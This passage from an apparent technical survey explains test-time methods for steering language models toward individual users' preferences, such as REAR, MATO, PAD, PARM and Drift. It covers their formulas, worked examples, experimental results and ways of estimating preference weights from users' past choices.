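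Token-level steering has no such ceiling, because the divergence adds up over tokens. In the example above, a strength of 1 shifts the first user's next-word distribution by a divergence of 0.08. A hundred similar choices would add up to about 8.1, which best-of-N could reach only with roughly 9,000 samples. The total is smaller in real text because most tokens are nearly certain, but even a modest strength can move the model much further than choosing among ten samples can.

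Searching over ten blocks, with four candidates for each, generates as many tokens as best-of-4 but raises the limit tenfold, from 0.64 to 6.4.

A low limit is useful when the reward is flawed, because every candidate is something the frozen model would plausibly write. It is a drawback when the user wants something that rarely appears in the samples. A gentler version, soft best-of-N, samples a candidate with probability proportional to exp(β × reward). *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs* (2025) reports that this stays close to the target distribution and exploits reward errors less than always taking the top score does.

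### REAR: turning up one preference

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *REAR*, apply the prompting idea to whole or partial answers. The user states a preference in words, such as a dislike of games as a way to study. The frozen model then computes each answer's log-probability twice, with and without the preference in the prompt. The first term in the score below measures how well the answer fits the question, and the bracket measures the effect of the preference:

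score = log P(answer, given the question) + λ × [log P(answer, given the question and preference) − log P(answer, given the question)]

With λ = 1, the score is the model's log-probability with the preference in the prompt. A higher λ gives the preference more influence. Suppose answer A has a log-probability of −40 without the preference and −38 with it, and answer B has −30 and −29. At λ = 1, A scores −38 and B scores −29, so B ranks higher. At λ = 20, A scores 0 and B scores −10, so A ranks higher.

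Zhang and colleagues set λ to 20 for most tests, ten times Drift's strength. This large value works because REAR only ranks text that the frozen model has already sampled, and never adds the rewards to the probabilities of individual tokens.

The experiments paired REAR with best-of-16 and with a tree search that extends several partial answers line by line. The frozen model was the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, and GPT-4.1 judged how well its answers followed stated preferences. Qwen2.5 scored 67.0 when it always took the most likely token, 74.1 with REAR and best-of-16, and 77.7 with REAR and the tree search. A dedicated 8-billion-parameter reward model did worse than REAR as the best-of-16 scorer on three of four tasks. On a benchmark with more detailed instructions, the scores were much closer, at 75.3, 76.3 and 76.8 in the same order.

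The improvement was largest when other conversation came between the preference and the question. After five intervening turns, the ordinary score fell to 13.3, and the tree search raised it to 33.4. But after 100 turns, the scores were only 4.0 and 7.2. If the preference barely affects the frozen model's log-probabilities, REAR has little to amplify.

Ordinary decoding took 0.2 seconds per answer, best-of-16 with REAR took 2.8 seconds and the tree search took 9.6. Token-level methods aren't always faster. Amulet, which runs 60 optimization steps for each token, took 18.3 seconds and scored only 68.5 on the stated-preference test.

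REAR's experiments use one preference text at a time, so they don't test a list of weights. Replacing the bracketed difference with a weighted sum of several differences would amount to using Drift's rewards to rank answers.

### MATO: weights that change during the answer

MATO, a method by Luo and colleagues, takes several objectives stated in words and a weight for each. It computes the rewards by the same subtraction as Drift, using the frozen model instead of the small one. This removes the need to match tokenizers, but each objective requires a pass through the full model.

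MATO keeps the text coherent by multiplying the resulting distribution by another one, which comes from a single prompt listing all the objectives and their weights. It then strengthens the combined signal in 80 optimization steps per token. By the paper's update formula, each step only rescales the same shift in log-probabilities, so with the published settings, multiplying the original shift once by about 1.9 would give the same result.

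The larger departure from the basic rule is that the weights change as the answer grows. MATO adds up each objective's rewards over the text so far and shifts weight toward the objectives that are behind:

new weight ∝ user's weight × exp(−reward so far ÷ τ)

Suppose a user gives expertise and accessibility weights of 0.5 each, and the answer so far has rewards of 2 for expertise and 1 for accessibility. With τ = 1, the value used in the experiments, the weights become 0.27 and 0.73. A larger τ keeps them closer to the user's weights. For example, τ = 10 would give 0.48 and 0.52.

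The main test had 945 questions, each with four preferences of equal weight, and GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5 on each preference. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the average was 3.36 with no personalization, 3.97 with the preferences listed in the prompt and 4.08 with MATO. The score on the worst-served preference rose from 2.04 to 2.96 with the prompt and 3.22 with MATO. Most of the improvement therefore came from the prompt. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, MATO scored 0.06 higher than the prompt on average and 0.08 higher on the worst-served preference.

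Steering helped more when there were more objectives. With two objectives, MATO scored 4.33 and the prompt alone 4.31, while with six they scored 3.88 and 3.51. The prompt alone took 0.06 seconds per token. MATO took 0.16 seconds with two objectives and 0.56 with ten, or 0.12 to 0.15 when the passes ran in parallel. Luo and colleagues accept that prompting may be the better choice for two to four objectives when speed matters.

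### Do changing weights still honour the request?

Whether MATO should adjust the weights depends on what the user meant by them. With fixed weights of 0.5 each, an answer that scores 4 for expertise and 0 for accessibility gets the same total as one that scores 2 for each. Someone who asks for both in equal measure probably wants the second answer, which MATO's adjustment favours. But if the weights came from fitting a weighted sum to the person's past choices, changing them is inconsistent with the model that produced them.

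Son and colleagues' method takes no weights from the user. At each step it recomputes the least favourable weights, which steers the answer toward improving whichever objective scores lowest. This makes sense for safety, where no objective should fall too low, but it can't represent one person's preference for brevity over warmth.

MATO preserves some of the user's intention. When Luo and colleagues gave evidence a weight of 0.2 and implications a weight of 0.8, the reward for implications overtook the reward for evidence and stayed ahead. However, this example checks MATO with its own rewards. A better test varied the weights on helpfulness and humour and scored the answers with two separate reward models. MATO offered a better range of trade-offs than methods that put the weights in the prompt.

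The formula still limits the effect of the user's weights. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and τ = 1, the two objectives have equal influence when the reward for the favoured one is higher by log 4, or about 1.4. If the gap grows further, the less important objective has more influence. Because the rewards are sums over tokens, a gap of 1.4 could arise within a few sentences, and the threshold is the same for long and short answers.

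The adjustment also assumes that rewards are comparable across objectives, which the paper does not establish. For example, when a question has nothing harmful in it, naming harmlessness in the prompt barely changes the text, so the harmlessness reward stays near zero and MATO treats the objective as neglected. MATO then shifts weight to harmlessness, where there is nothing to improve, and the other objectives lose influence.

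Early imbalances also persist in a running total. In a test on 100 questions, Luo and colleagues replaced the total with an average that favours recent tokens. The mean score rose from 2.76 to 2.88, and the answers became slightly shorter. To stay closer to the user's weights, a developer could also raise τ or keep the weights fixed. On a small Qwen model, fixed weights lowered the average score only from 2.99 to 2.88.

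### Too much strength and conflicting rewards

High guidance strength makes rare mistakes common. Suppose the frozen model gives a garbled token a probability of 0.1%, and the rewards wrongly give it a weighted score of 3. If this token is a fourth option alongside the three opening words in the example, with the weights of the user who values brevity, its probability is about 2% at strength 1, 21% at strength 2 and 78% at strength 3. *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation* (2026) similarly warns about maximizing the reward alone.

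*SyRuP* (2026) guards against this by using the rewards to choose only among the tokens to which the frozen model gives the highest probability, so the garbled token never becomes a candidate. Drift filters only after steering, keeping the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the adjusted probability, so a bad token may be among them. Kim and colleagues found that steering raised the average uncertainty about the next token from 0.27 to 0.63 bits. They note that this can make the text more varied but also makes unreliable tokens more likely.

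The personal reward can't reveal this problem, since it keeps rising. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* shows the same pattern in best-of-N. As N grew, a standard Bradley-Terry reward model gave its own selections the highest scores of the three models tested, while a separate reference model rated those selections lowest. Developers therefore need a second measure that isn't used for steering. For REAR, that measure was a judge's helpfulness score, which fell as λ increased even though answers followed the preference more closely.

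Conflicting dimensions cause a less noticeable failure. If a user gives brevity and warmth equal weights in the opening-word example, the two rewards cancel for every word. The frozen model's probabilities stay at 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 whatever the guidance strength, so steering adds neither quality. An answer that hardly differs from the unsteered one despite large weights is a sign of this problem. Scoring longer pieces of text can help, because "Poor you, rest it for a week" is both brief and warm even though no single opening word is.

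## Feeding a stated preference to one token-level reward model

Steering with separate rewards gets slower as the number of reward dimensions grows, because each dimension needs its own pass at every token. A single reward model can instead take the user's preference as an input and return one score for each possible next token. Users can state the preference in words, as in PAD, or as a list of weights, as in PARM. Either way, all users share the same frozen model and reward model, and only the preference input changes.

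### PAD: weights predicted from words

In PAD, a method from Chen and colleagues, the user writes a short preference, such as "expert and comprehensive". PAD uses the same weighted sum as reward factorization, but with features of the next token instead of reward dimensions. The features depend on the token and the text before it, while the weights depend only on the written preference. The 4,096 features are learned in training and have no names, so the user can't read or correct the weights and can only reword the preference.

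Looking ahead takes little computation because the weights are kept separate from the text. The weights stay fixed throughout the answer, so the value function, which also counts later rewards, is the same weighted sum applied to each feature's expected total over the current token and the rest of the answer. These expected totals are called successor features in reinforcement learning.

Suppose there are only two features, brevity and warmth, and the expected totals are (3, 0.5) after opening with "Rest" and (1, 2) after opening with "Sorry". For a user with weights (0.8, 0.2), "Rest" is worth 2.5 and "Sorry" 1.2. For a user with weights (0.2, 0.8), they are worth 1.0 and 1.8. Serving the second user only requires multiplying the same totals by new weights, without any new training.

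PAD doesn't compute these totals one by one. It trains a copy of a language model and compares the copy with the original:

token-level reward = log(trained model's probability of the token ÷ original model's probability of the token)

If training raises the probability of "Rest" from 20% to 40%, the reward is log 2, or about 0.69. Drift's reward is also a difference between two log-probabilities, but Drift changes the prompt to get it, while PAD trains the model. In theory, a perfectly trained log-ratio measures how much a token improves the expected value of the whole answer, including later rewards. PAD treats the log-ratio as a list of 4,096 numbers, which the user's weights combine into one score.

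The training data are pairs of answers in which one fits a written preference better. The model adds up the weighted log-ratios over each answer's tokens, and the difference between the two sums goes into the usual Bradley-Terry penalty. Training has two stages:

1. All the weights stay at 1 while the main network learns the features.
2. The main network stays fixed while a small added layer, called a head, learns to predict the weights from the written preference.

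The second stage can only reweight the features the first stage learned. The features and the preference weights may also be less separate than the theory assumes, because the training prompts put the written preference before the user's question, so the features can depend on the preference too.

At decoding time, PAD uses the general steering rule with a default guidance strength of 1. It considers only the frozen model's ten most probable next tokens and picks the highest-scoring one instead of sampling.

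In the sore knee example, the frozen model gives "You" a probability of 0.50, "Rest" 0.30 and "Sorry" 0.20. If the user's preference gives "Rest" a reward of 0.69 and "You" a reward of 0, the weight of "Rest" doubles to 0.60 while "You" stays at 0.50, so "Rest" becomes the top candidate. As in SyRuP, limiting the candidates keeps out most garbled tokens.

### Preferences that training did not cover

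PAD's main theoretical claim is that it also works for new preferences. Chen and colleagues adapt a bound from reinforcement learning:

shortfall in value ≤ number of tokens × largest feature size × distance from the new weights to the nearest trained weights

The shortfall is the difference in quality between the best possible answers for the new preference and the answers produced by reusing what the model learned for old ones. Answers for a new preference close to a trained one should therefore be nearly as good.

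The bound assumes that the reward is exactly a weighted sum of the features, that the new user's weights are known, and that training has found the optimal values for every old preference. It also applies to a decoder that keeps all these solutions and picks the best one at each token, but PAD's decoder has a single reward model and doesn't do this. The guarantee is also loose. With features of size 1, an answer of 128 tokens and a distance of 0.1, it allows a reward shortfall of 12.8. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward gap of 3 is enough for the better answer to be preferred with 95% probability.

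A more basic problem is that successor features describe only one way of continuing the text. In the example above, the totals for "Sorry" were (1, 2) because the model followed it with a long expression of sympathy. If it had continued with "Sorry, rest it" instead, the totals might have been (3.5, 1). For the user with weights (0.8, 0.2), that answer is worth 3.0, more than the 2.5 from opening with "Rest". The stored totals still rank "Rest" first because they are based on how the model used to continue. Applying new weights to these totals gives the correct value of the old behaviour, but a different behaviour may be best for those weights.

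### What PAD's experiments found

Chen and colleagues used synthetic prompts in place of real users. Each prompt named one or more of three qualities (helpfulness, harmlessness and humour), all of which appeared in PAD's training data. They used a frozen Llama model with 8 billion parameters and limited answers to 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words. GPT-4 compared the Llama model's plain answers with those of PAD and nine other methods on two sets of prompts, P-Soups and HelpSteer2.

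Average win rates against the plain answers for PAD and its closest competitors were:

| | P-Soups | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| PAD, one quality at a time | 84% | 80% |
| PAD, all three at once | 78% | 69% |
| Preference in the prompt, one quality | 78% | 75% |
| Preference in the prompt, all three | 76% | 60% |
| MetaAligner, one quality | 77% | 73% |
| MetaAligner, all three | 71% | 72% |
| Personalized soups | 81% | 68% |

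PAD was the best method when it targeted one quality, but putting the preference in the prompt came within six percentage points and took almost no extra work. With three qualities at once, PAD led prompting by only two points on P-Soups. On HelpSteer2, it fell behind MetaAligner, which trains a second model to rewrite the first one's answers. PAD's win rate on helpfulness in that test was 43%, so steering toward all three qualities probably made the answers less helpful than the unsteered model's.

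Separate reward models also scored the answers. Their average score on P-Soups rose from 0.32 to 1.28 when PAD steered toward one quality at a time, but more than four fifths of the increase came from humour. The frozen model rarely joked unprompted, so humour had a lot of room to improve. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these scores sometimes differ from GPT-4's judgments. When PAD steered an older Llama model, the average score fell from 0.97 to 0.96, yet GPT-4 preferred the steered answers 79% of the time.

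The PAD paper tests new preferences with combinations of "expert", "informative" and "creative" and their opposites. GPT-4 compared answers from PAD, prompting and MetaAligner with the frozen model's unmodified answers, and PAD had the highest win rate for all eight combinations. However, the qualities tested may not have been new to PAD, because its training data included ratings for complexity and verbosity, which are close to expertise and amount of information, and the paper illustrates its training prompts with the phrase "expert and comprehensive". The result supports transfer to related preferences, but a preference unlike anything in training would be a harder test.

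PAD also provides a comparison that Drift's experiments lacked, between token-level steering and best-of-N with the same rewards:

| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humour | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model alone | 1.06 | 0.83 | −0.92 | 120 s |
| Steering, highest-scoring token | 1.34 | 1.03 | 0.82 | 256 s |
| Steering, sampled token | 1.33 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 358 s |
| Best-of-10 | 1.21 | 1.09 | −0.78 | 1,250 s |

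Best-of-10 was slightly better for harmlessness and somewhat worse for helpfulness, but it barely improved humour, because few of the frozen model's answers were funny. This is good evidence that token-level steering matters most when the user wants something the frozen model rarely produces.

Steering took two to three times as long as ordinary decoding and needed about 17 GB more memory, roughly doubling the total. Raising the guidance strength increased the rewards at first, but past a certain point helpfulness and harmlessness fell. Considering more than ten candidate tokens made little difference.

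Chen and colleagues point out that real preferences are often implicit in a person's questions and past conversations. PAD can still use these preferences if something else puts them into words. *CARD* (2026), which proposes a rival method, ran PAD as a baseline on written summaries of each user's profile.

### PARM: a reward model that takes the weights as input

A verbal request such as "be helpful and harmless" doesn't specify how much helpfulness to give up for a little more safety. *PARM* (Preference-Aware Autoregressive Reward Model; Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) lets the user state the trade-off in numbers, for example 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness. An autoregressive reward model is a language model whose log-probability for each token serves as that token's reward.

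An earlier method, GenARM, trains one such model per objective and adds up their log-probabilities with the user's weights. PARM trains a single model and uses the weights to change its parameters. It builds on LoRA, a standard way to adapt a large model cheaply. LoRA leaves each large parameter matrix as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A. PARM puts a small square matrix between them:

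adapted parameters = original parameters + scale × B × W × A

With the published settings, W is an eight-by-eight matrix. One four-by-four block is the same for everyone and holds what the objectives have in common. A linear layer computes the 16 entries of another four-by-four block from the user's preference weights, and the remaining entries are zero. The preference weights directly set only these 16 numbers for each adapted matrix, but the numbers change how the whole reward model scores text. W also makes the adaptation more flexible. Lin and colleagues prove that B × W × A can combine 64 independent patterns of change, compared with eight for B × A.

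Each training step draws a random set of preference weights, sets the reward model's parameters accordingly, and computes a separate Bradley-Terry penalty on the choices for each objective. It then sums the penalties using the same preference weights and adjusts the model to reduce the total. After enough steps, the model has learned a reward for every set of preference weights, including sets that were never drawn.

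The result is no longer a weighted sum of rewards, and this can change which answer is preferred. Suppose answer A is more helpful than answer B by 0.1 but more harmful by 5. With weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, a weighted sum gives A 0.08 for helpfulness and subtracts 1.0 for harm, so B scores higher. PARM's training data record only that A won on helpfulness and B won on harmlessness. For this pair alone, the weighted penalty is smallest when the model gives A an 80% probability of being preferred, whatever the size of the gaps. A model trained on thousands of pairs won't fit each one exactly, but the penalty still doesn't count a severe harm more than a mild one.

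### How well the weights control the answers

PARM's main test used prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. The frozen model was the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca, and two existing reward models scored helpfulness and harmlessness. Lin and colleagues tried eleven sets of weights, from all harmlessness to all helpfulness, and summarized the scores using hypervolume and mean inner product. For hypervolume, they plotted each set of weights as a point, with average helpfulness on one axis and average harmlessness on the other, and measured the area that the points cover from a fixed corner. For the mean inner product, they multiplied each average score by the user's weight for it, added the results, and averaged these sums over all the sets of weights.

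PARM had a hypervolume of 113.4 and a mean inner product of 2.59, compared with 99.3 and 0.80 for GenARM. MOD, which retrains the language model itself for each objective and then blends the outputs, had 90.0 and 2.15. When a 7-billion-parameter PARM guided a frozen 65-billion-parameter model, its hypervolume was 121.7 and GenARM's was 114.8.

In a second test, a reward model with 1.1 billion parameters guided a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. PARM's hypervolume was 82.1, compared with 44.4 for GenARM. PARM had a third as many trainable parameters as GenARM, but it cut the time to generate 512 tokens by only about a fifth, from 48 seconds to 39, because the frozen model does most of the computation. The time saved is greater when the reward model is larger.

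Neither measure tests specifically whether the weights had the intended effect. A method that ignored the weights and always scored 3 on both objectives would have a mean inner product of 3, better than PARM's. The individual answers are more informative. When asked how to commit insurance fraud without getting caught, the model listed methods if helpfulness had all the weight and refused if harmlessness did. With equal weights, it began as if it would help the user avoid detection, then advised making only accurate claims.

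The first of these answers also shows a risk of setting weights to zero. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), which studies language models trained to take weights as input, notes that an objective with a weight of zero may end up worse than necessary, even where improving it would not worsen the others. A slider that lets users set the weight on harmlessness to zero therefore allows harm that benefits no other objective, as well as useful trade-offs.

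### Successors in 2026

Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) argue in *UniARM* that PARM's separate parameters for each objective interfere with one another. Their model computes one set of internal features for everyone, then adjusts them for each user. It converts a short description of each objective into a list of numbers, averages these lists using the user's preference weights, and derives a scale and a shift for every feature from the result. For example, a scale adjustment of 0.5 and a shift of −0.3 change a feature value of 2 to (1 + 0.5) × 2 − 0.3 = 2.7.

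UniARM also partly fixes the vote-counting problem. It keeps PARM's penalty and adds a second one, whose labels come from comparing the two answers' weighted total scores. In the example above, B would win under the second penalty because the size of the harm counts. Adding this penalty raised the hypervolume from 123.5 to 129.2 and the mean inner product from 3.23 to 3.58, compared with 109.0 and 2.75 for PARM in the same experiments. UniARM was no slower than PARM. Its improvement over PARM was smaller with a 65-billion-parameter frozen model, where the hypervolume was 131.8 for UniARM and 120.9 for PARM.

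The same reward models that labeled UniARM's training data also scored its final answers, so a method that learned to exploit those models' mistakes would score higher on this test. No people checked the answers.

PARM's lead over GenARM is also less secure than these two papers suggest. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reran the safety test in *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment*, and PARM had the lowest hypervolume of the older methods, at 102.6, compared with 110.7 for GenARM and 114.1 for MOD. With the 65-billion-parameter model, PARM again scored lower than GenARM, at 222.0 compared with 262.2. Their set-up differed in several ways, including always picking the highest-scoring token and testing weights on helpfulness only from 0.1 to 0.8. Scores from different papers aren't comparable, but a clearly better method should still rank higher after such changes.

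The paper's method, CAGE, treats the objectives as players in a game. At each token, each player chooses how much of its weighted reward to apply, from none to all, given what the others apply. The outcome provably maximizes the user's weighted reward minus two penalties for departing from the frozen model, both of which grow with the number of objectives. So the user's weights keep their usual meaning, and the game mainly changes how far the decoder departs from the frozen model to follow them.

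CAGE normally needs one reward model per objective. The CAGE+ variant gets all its rewards from a single PARM-style model by querying it with different weights. CAGE+ reached a hypervolume of 176.6, compared with 102.6 for PARM. The two use the same kind of reward model, so much of PARM's weakness in this test seems to come from how it combines objectives. On the three-objective task, however, CAGE barely improved on GenARM, scoring 7.26 compared with 7.17.

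### Can people say what they want?

PAD, PARM and their successors assume that the input describes the user correctly. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) questions this assumption for numeric weights, which it says PARM and other methods depend on, and questions what "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" is supposed to mean. The user would have to know how each score behaves and how much the answer changes when a weight goes from 0.5 to 0.6.

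Importance ratings are also hard to turn into weights. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* compared how 1,396 PRISM participants rated the importance of seven qualities with the scores they later gave to answers. Thirty-three people rated all seven qualities the same, so their ratings give no information about trade-offs.

The other participants' priorities did correspond to their later scores, but only when people judged the qualities. People who gave a quality a relatively high priority tended to favour answers from models that other participants considered strong on it, but not answers that scored higher on a measure computed from the text, such as one based on word lists. A stated weight on "creativity" is therefore more likely to work if the creativity reward comes from people's judgements than if it counts features of the text.

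Participants' written requests about length predicted how much weight they gave length in their scores, but their ratings of the seven qualities did not. Those who asked for shorter answers, even in earlier conversations, gave length less weight, and those who asked for longer answers gave it more. A control labelled "shorter or longer" is therefore better supported than one labelled with an abstract quality.

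Shenfeld and colleagues compared stated preferences with weights inferred from choices. Each PRISM participant wrote instructions for how a model should behave, which served as a system prompt. Answers written with these instructions won 61.9% of comparisons with non-personalized answers. Answers steered by PReF won 76.7% with weights inferred from five choices and 80.2% with ten.

As in PReF's other PRISM experiments, a language model simulated the participants, making both the choices that PReF learned from and the final comparisons. The comparison therefore favours PReF wherever a simulated participant's tastes differ from the real participant's, because PReF could learn the simulated tastes directly, while the written instructions described the real person.

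PReF also used a reward to guide decoding, while the written instructions only changed the prompt. Shenfeld and colleagues report that PReF's win rate on PRISM was about ten percentage points higher than that of a shared reward model. This implies that steering with no personal information would have had a win rate close to 70%, which is higher than the written instructions achieved. Perhaps half of PReF's lead therefore comes from reward-guided decoding rather than from knowing the user better. Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PReF with 28 real volunteers, but that study didn't include written instructions.

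Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, made this comparison with real people, but for gambles, not text. Their 267 participants chose between 13 pairs of lotteries, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. They could look at their earlier choices while writing, and they had money at stake. Claude Opus 4.5 then predicted their choices in 13 new pairs. It was right 74% of the time given the earlier choices, 71% given the instructions, and 65% given no information about the person.

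Two past choices were enough to match the participants' written instructions, except on easy lotteries that almost everyone would decide the same way. The difficulty seems to lie in how participants wrote the instructions, since accuracy rose to 73% when Claude wrote them based on the person's choices. Claude's versions averaged about 1,500 characters, compared with about 240 for the participants'.

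The three-point advantage is an average that doesn't hold for everyone. Choices worked better for 46% of participants and instructions for 28%, with the rest tied. Participants were also poor judges of which worked better for them. When they had to pick one of the two agents to act for them, 56% of those for whom it mattered picked the more accurate one, which is not reliably better than chance.

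A system that accepts both instructions and past choices must decide what to do when they conflict. In the lottery experiment, the two led Claude to different predictions about a quarter of the time. Given both, Claude followed the instructions in 67% of these cases, while GPT-5.4 did so in 49% of its own conflicting cases. Testing which source better predicts a few held-out choices by the user would be a sounder basis for the decision than the model's habits or the user's guess.

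Both sources may reveal little about what a person wants from text. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, adding any personal information improved the prediction of new choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of what everyone likes improved it by 1.11. Participants differed consistently in how they weighed length and some other features, but about six conversations per person provided too little data to measure those differences well.

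## Estimating weights from a user's past choices

Many people can't say how much brevity matters to them, but they often choose between shorter and longer answers. Given a set of reward dimensions, those choices are enough to estimate a user's preference weights. The method is logistic regression, a standard way to predict yes-or-no outcomes, applied to the differences between the two answers' scores on each dimension.

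### Logistic regression on score differences

Each past choice supplies one difference per dimension, the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's. In the sore knee example, answer A scores (2, 0) for brevity and warmth and answer B scores (0.5, 1), so a user who picks A contributes (1.5, −1). Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of that choice is the logistic function of 1.5w₁ − w₂, where w₁ and w₂ are the user's weights for brevity and warmth. Only the weights are unknown, so the task is to find the values that make the user's choices as probable as possible. As Shenfeld and colleagues note, this is much easier than training PReF's reward dimensions, where both the rewards and the weights are unknown. With the rewards fixed, an optimizer can't get stuck on a poor solution.

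A short record of choices causes a different problem. Take a single dimension and a user whose chosen answer scored higher by 1 in all five comparisons. A weight of 1 gives each choice a probability of 73%, a weight of 5 gives it 99%, and a larger weight always fits better still. The best-fitting weight is infinite, which would mean that the user never picks the lower-scoring answer. Five choices can't justify that, and steering with an enormous weight would ruin the text. The remedy is to subtract a penalty for large weights:

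quantity to maximize = sum of the log-probabilities of the user's choices − (penalty ÷ 2) × sum of the squared weights

PReF uses this penalty, but the paper's formula for new users has a plus sign in front of it. Because the formula is maximized, the plus sign would favour large weights and make the problem worse.

For the one-dimensional example, the weights come out as follows:

| Choices for and against the higher-scoring answer | Weight with no penalty | Weight with a penalty of 1 | Predicted chance of choosing the higher-scoring answer, with the penalty |
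|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 0 | Infinite | 1.18 | 76% |
| 4 and 1 | 1.39 | 0.68 | 66% |
| 40 and 10 | 1.39 | 1.24 | 78% |

The user is equally consistent in the last two rows, but the penalty halves the weight after five choices and lowers it by only about a tenth after fifty.

A penalty can't make up for uninformative pairs. If the only record is one choice of A over B, a penalty of 1 gives weights of 0.43 for brevity and −0.28 for warmth. The user with true weights of (0.8, 0.2) mildly likes warmth but still makes this choice 73% of the time. The estimated warmth weight is negative because A is both briefer and colder than B. Separating the two preferences requires pairs that differ mainly in one quality, which is a reason to choose a new user's comparisons deliberately.

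### Drift's shortcut

Drift estimates weights for 41 attributes, often from only a few dozen choices. Kim and colleagues add up each attribute's score differences over all the choices, then scale the list of totals to length one, which avoids the optimization. With just two attributes, if the totals are 3 for "emotional" and 4 for "concise", the length is √(3² + 4²) = 5 and the weights are (0.6, 0.8). To include a new choice, they only have to add its score differences to the totals and rescale.

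Drift's weights are proportional to those that logistic regression reaches after one gradient step from zero, where every choice has a predicted probability of 50% and counts equally. In later steps, choices that the regression already predicts well count less. A very large penalty would keep the regression close to its first step, so Drift's estimate resembles a heavily penalized regression. This may be why Drift does well with little data.

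The shortcut gives overlapping attributes too much weight. Suppose the list also includes "empathetic", with the same scores as "emotional". The totals become (3, 3, 4) and the weights (0.51, 0.51, 0.69). The duplicated quality now has a combined weight of 1.03 and outweighs conciseness, although the user's choices haven't changed. Logistic regression mostly splits the weight between the copies. In the example with 40 choices for and 10 against, duplicating the dimension raises the combined weight only from 1.24 to 1.31.

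Differences in scale are also a problem. An attribute whose scores vary twice as much gets twice the total, and so twice the weight relative to the others. The decoder multiplies this doubled weight by the doubled scores, so the attribute has four times its former influence. Dividing each attribute's scores by their standard deviation, both when adding them up and when decoding, would remove this effect. Logistic regression instead gives a lower weight to an attribute whose scores vary more.

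Scaling the weights to length one also discards information about how consistent the user's choices are. A user who chooses at random gets weights as large as those of a user who has made 500 consistent choices, so both get the same guidance strength.

Kim and colleagues compared their estimate with a form of logistic regression on the choices of one PRISM participant and found the regression unstable. However, they labelled each chosen answer 1 and each rejected answer 0, which is misleading because an answer that beats a poor alternative may lose to a good one. They didn't test regression on the differences between the answers' scores, so the result isn't evidence against that method.

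In the main experiment, GPT-4 played ten personas, and each method received between 10 and 500 of a persona's choices. Drift improved sharply up to 100 choices and then levelled off. Kim and colleagues reported 70% accuracy for Drift with 50 choices, better than a conventional reward model trained on 500. Conventional reward models reached about 80% with thousands of choices, so one would probably overtake Drift for a user with a very long record.

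The test on real people covered six PRISM participants with more than 50 pairs each, and used 10 to 40 of each person's pairs for estimation. Reward models trained on the same few choices did little better than guessing, and Drift did clearly better with 40. But these participants had more pairs than most, since the PRISM average is about 20 by Kim and colleagues' count. The comparison also left out a reward model shared across users, which can predict about 60% of PRISM choices with no information about the person. Some of Drift's accuracy may therefore come from attributes that almost everybody likes.

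The estimates are at least easy to interpret. For one of the six people, who used language models only for learning languages, the average difference between chosen and rejected answers was 1.46 for "concise", −1.19 for "old-fashioned" and −1.09 for speaking in proverbs.

### Borrowing from other users

A penalty that pulls every weight toward zero treats a new user as someone with no preferences. The average weights of other users are often a better starting point. Suppose the average weight on a dimension is 1, and a new user's first choice is the response that scores 1 point lower on that dimension. The usual penalty, with a strength of 1, gives a weight of −0.40, which means the user dislikes the quality. Penalizing the distance from 1 instead gives 0.40, which means the user likes it less than average. This is the safer conclusion from a single choice.

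LoRe takes only the reward dimensions from other users and fits a new user's weights to that user's choices alone. It requires the weights to be non-negative and add up to one, which keeps them finite without a penalty, but a single choice can still make them extreme. If the dimensions are brevity and warmth, one choice of A over B would give weights of (1, 0), because any weight on warmth makes that choice less probable.

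The *LoRe* paper reports 71.0% accuracy on new PRISM users with about four choices each, compared with 61.0% for a shared reward model. When Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison, LoRe scored 59.7% and the shared model 60.2%. A formatting error that Eldagla and colleagues found in LoRe's code may explain why the results differ. LoRe did better on a dataset of human choices between summaries, where each new person supplied 50 choices. It led the shared model by about six percentage points in the original paper and two in the repeat when trained on 100 choices from each of the other annotators.

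In *PAL* (2024), each user has an ideal point, and answers closer to that point get a higher reward. The ideal point is a weighted average of a few prototypes learned from everyone's choices, so a new user's point always lies among them. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) implements PAL with a dot product instead of distance. This makes the model a form of reward factorization, with one reward dimension per prototype.

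Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, replace fitting with an encoder, a network that reads a few of a user's choices and outputs a Gaussian distribution over a list of numbers describing the user. The reward model takes a sample from that distribution as an extra input. The encoder learns from many users which choices tend to go together, so a new user needs no optimization. The numbers aren't preference weights, because the reward model can combine them with an answer in any way.

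Poddar and colleagues tested this method, called VPL, on simulated users, half of whom preferred the more helpful answer and half the more honest one. They kept only pairs on which the two groups disagreed. VPL predicted 76.4% of the choices, and a shared reward model predicted 47.2%.

VPL's success seems to depend on asking all users similar questions. In that test, it inferred each user's type from a small fixed pool of pairs (16 for the larger model). *CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) kept the same two types of user but had 10,000 users make eight choices each from a pool of about 26,000 pairs. VPL's accuracy on disputed pairs fell to 50.3%, no better than guessing.

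CoPL handles such sparse data with collaborative filtering, the technique behind many film and shopping recommendations. It builds a graph that links each user to the answers they chose and rejected, and a neural network passes information along the links. This lets CoPL find similarities between users who never judged the same pair. CoPL describes a new user by taking a weighted average of the descriptions of existing users who chose some of the same answers. It weights each existing user by how well their predicted preferences match the new user's choices.

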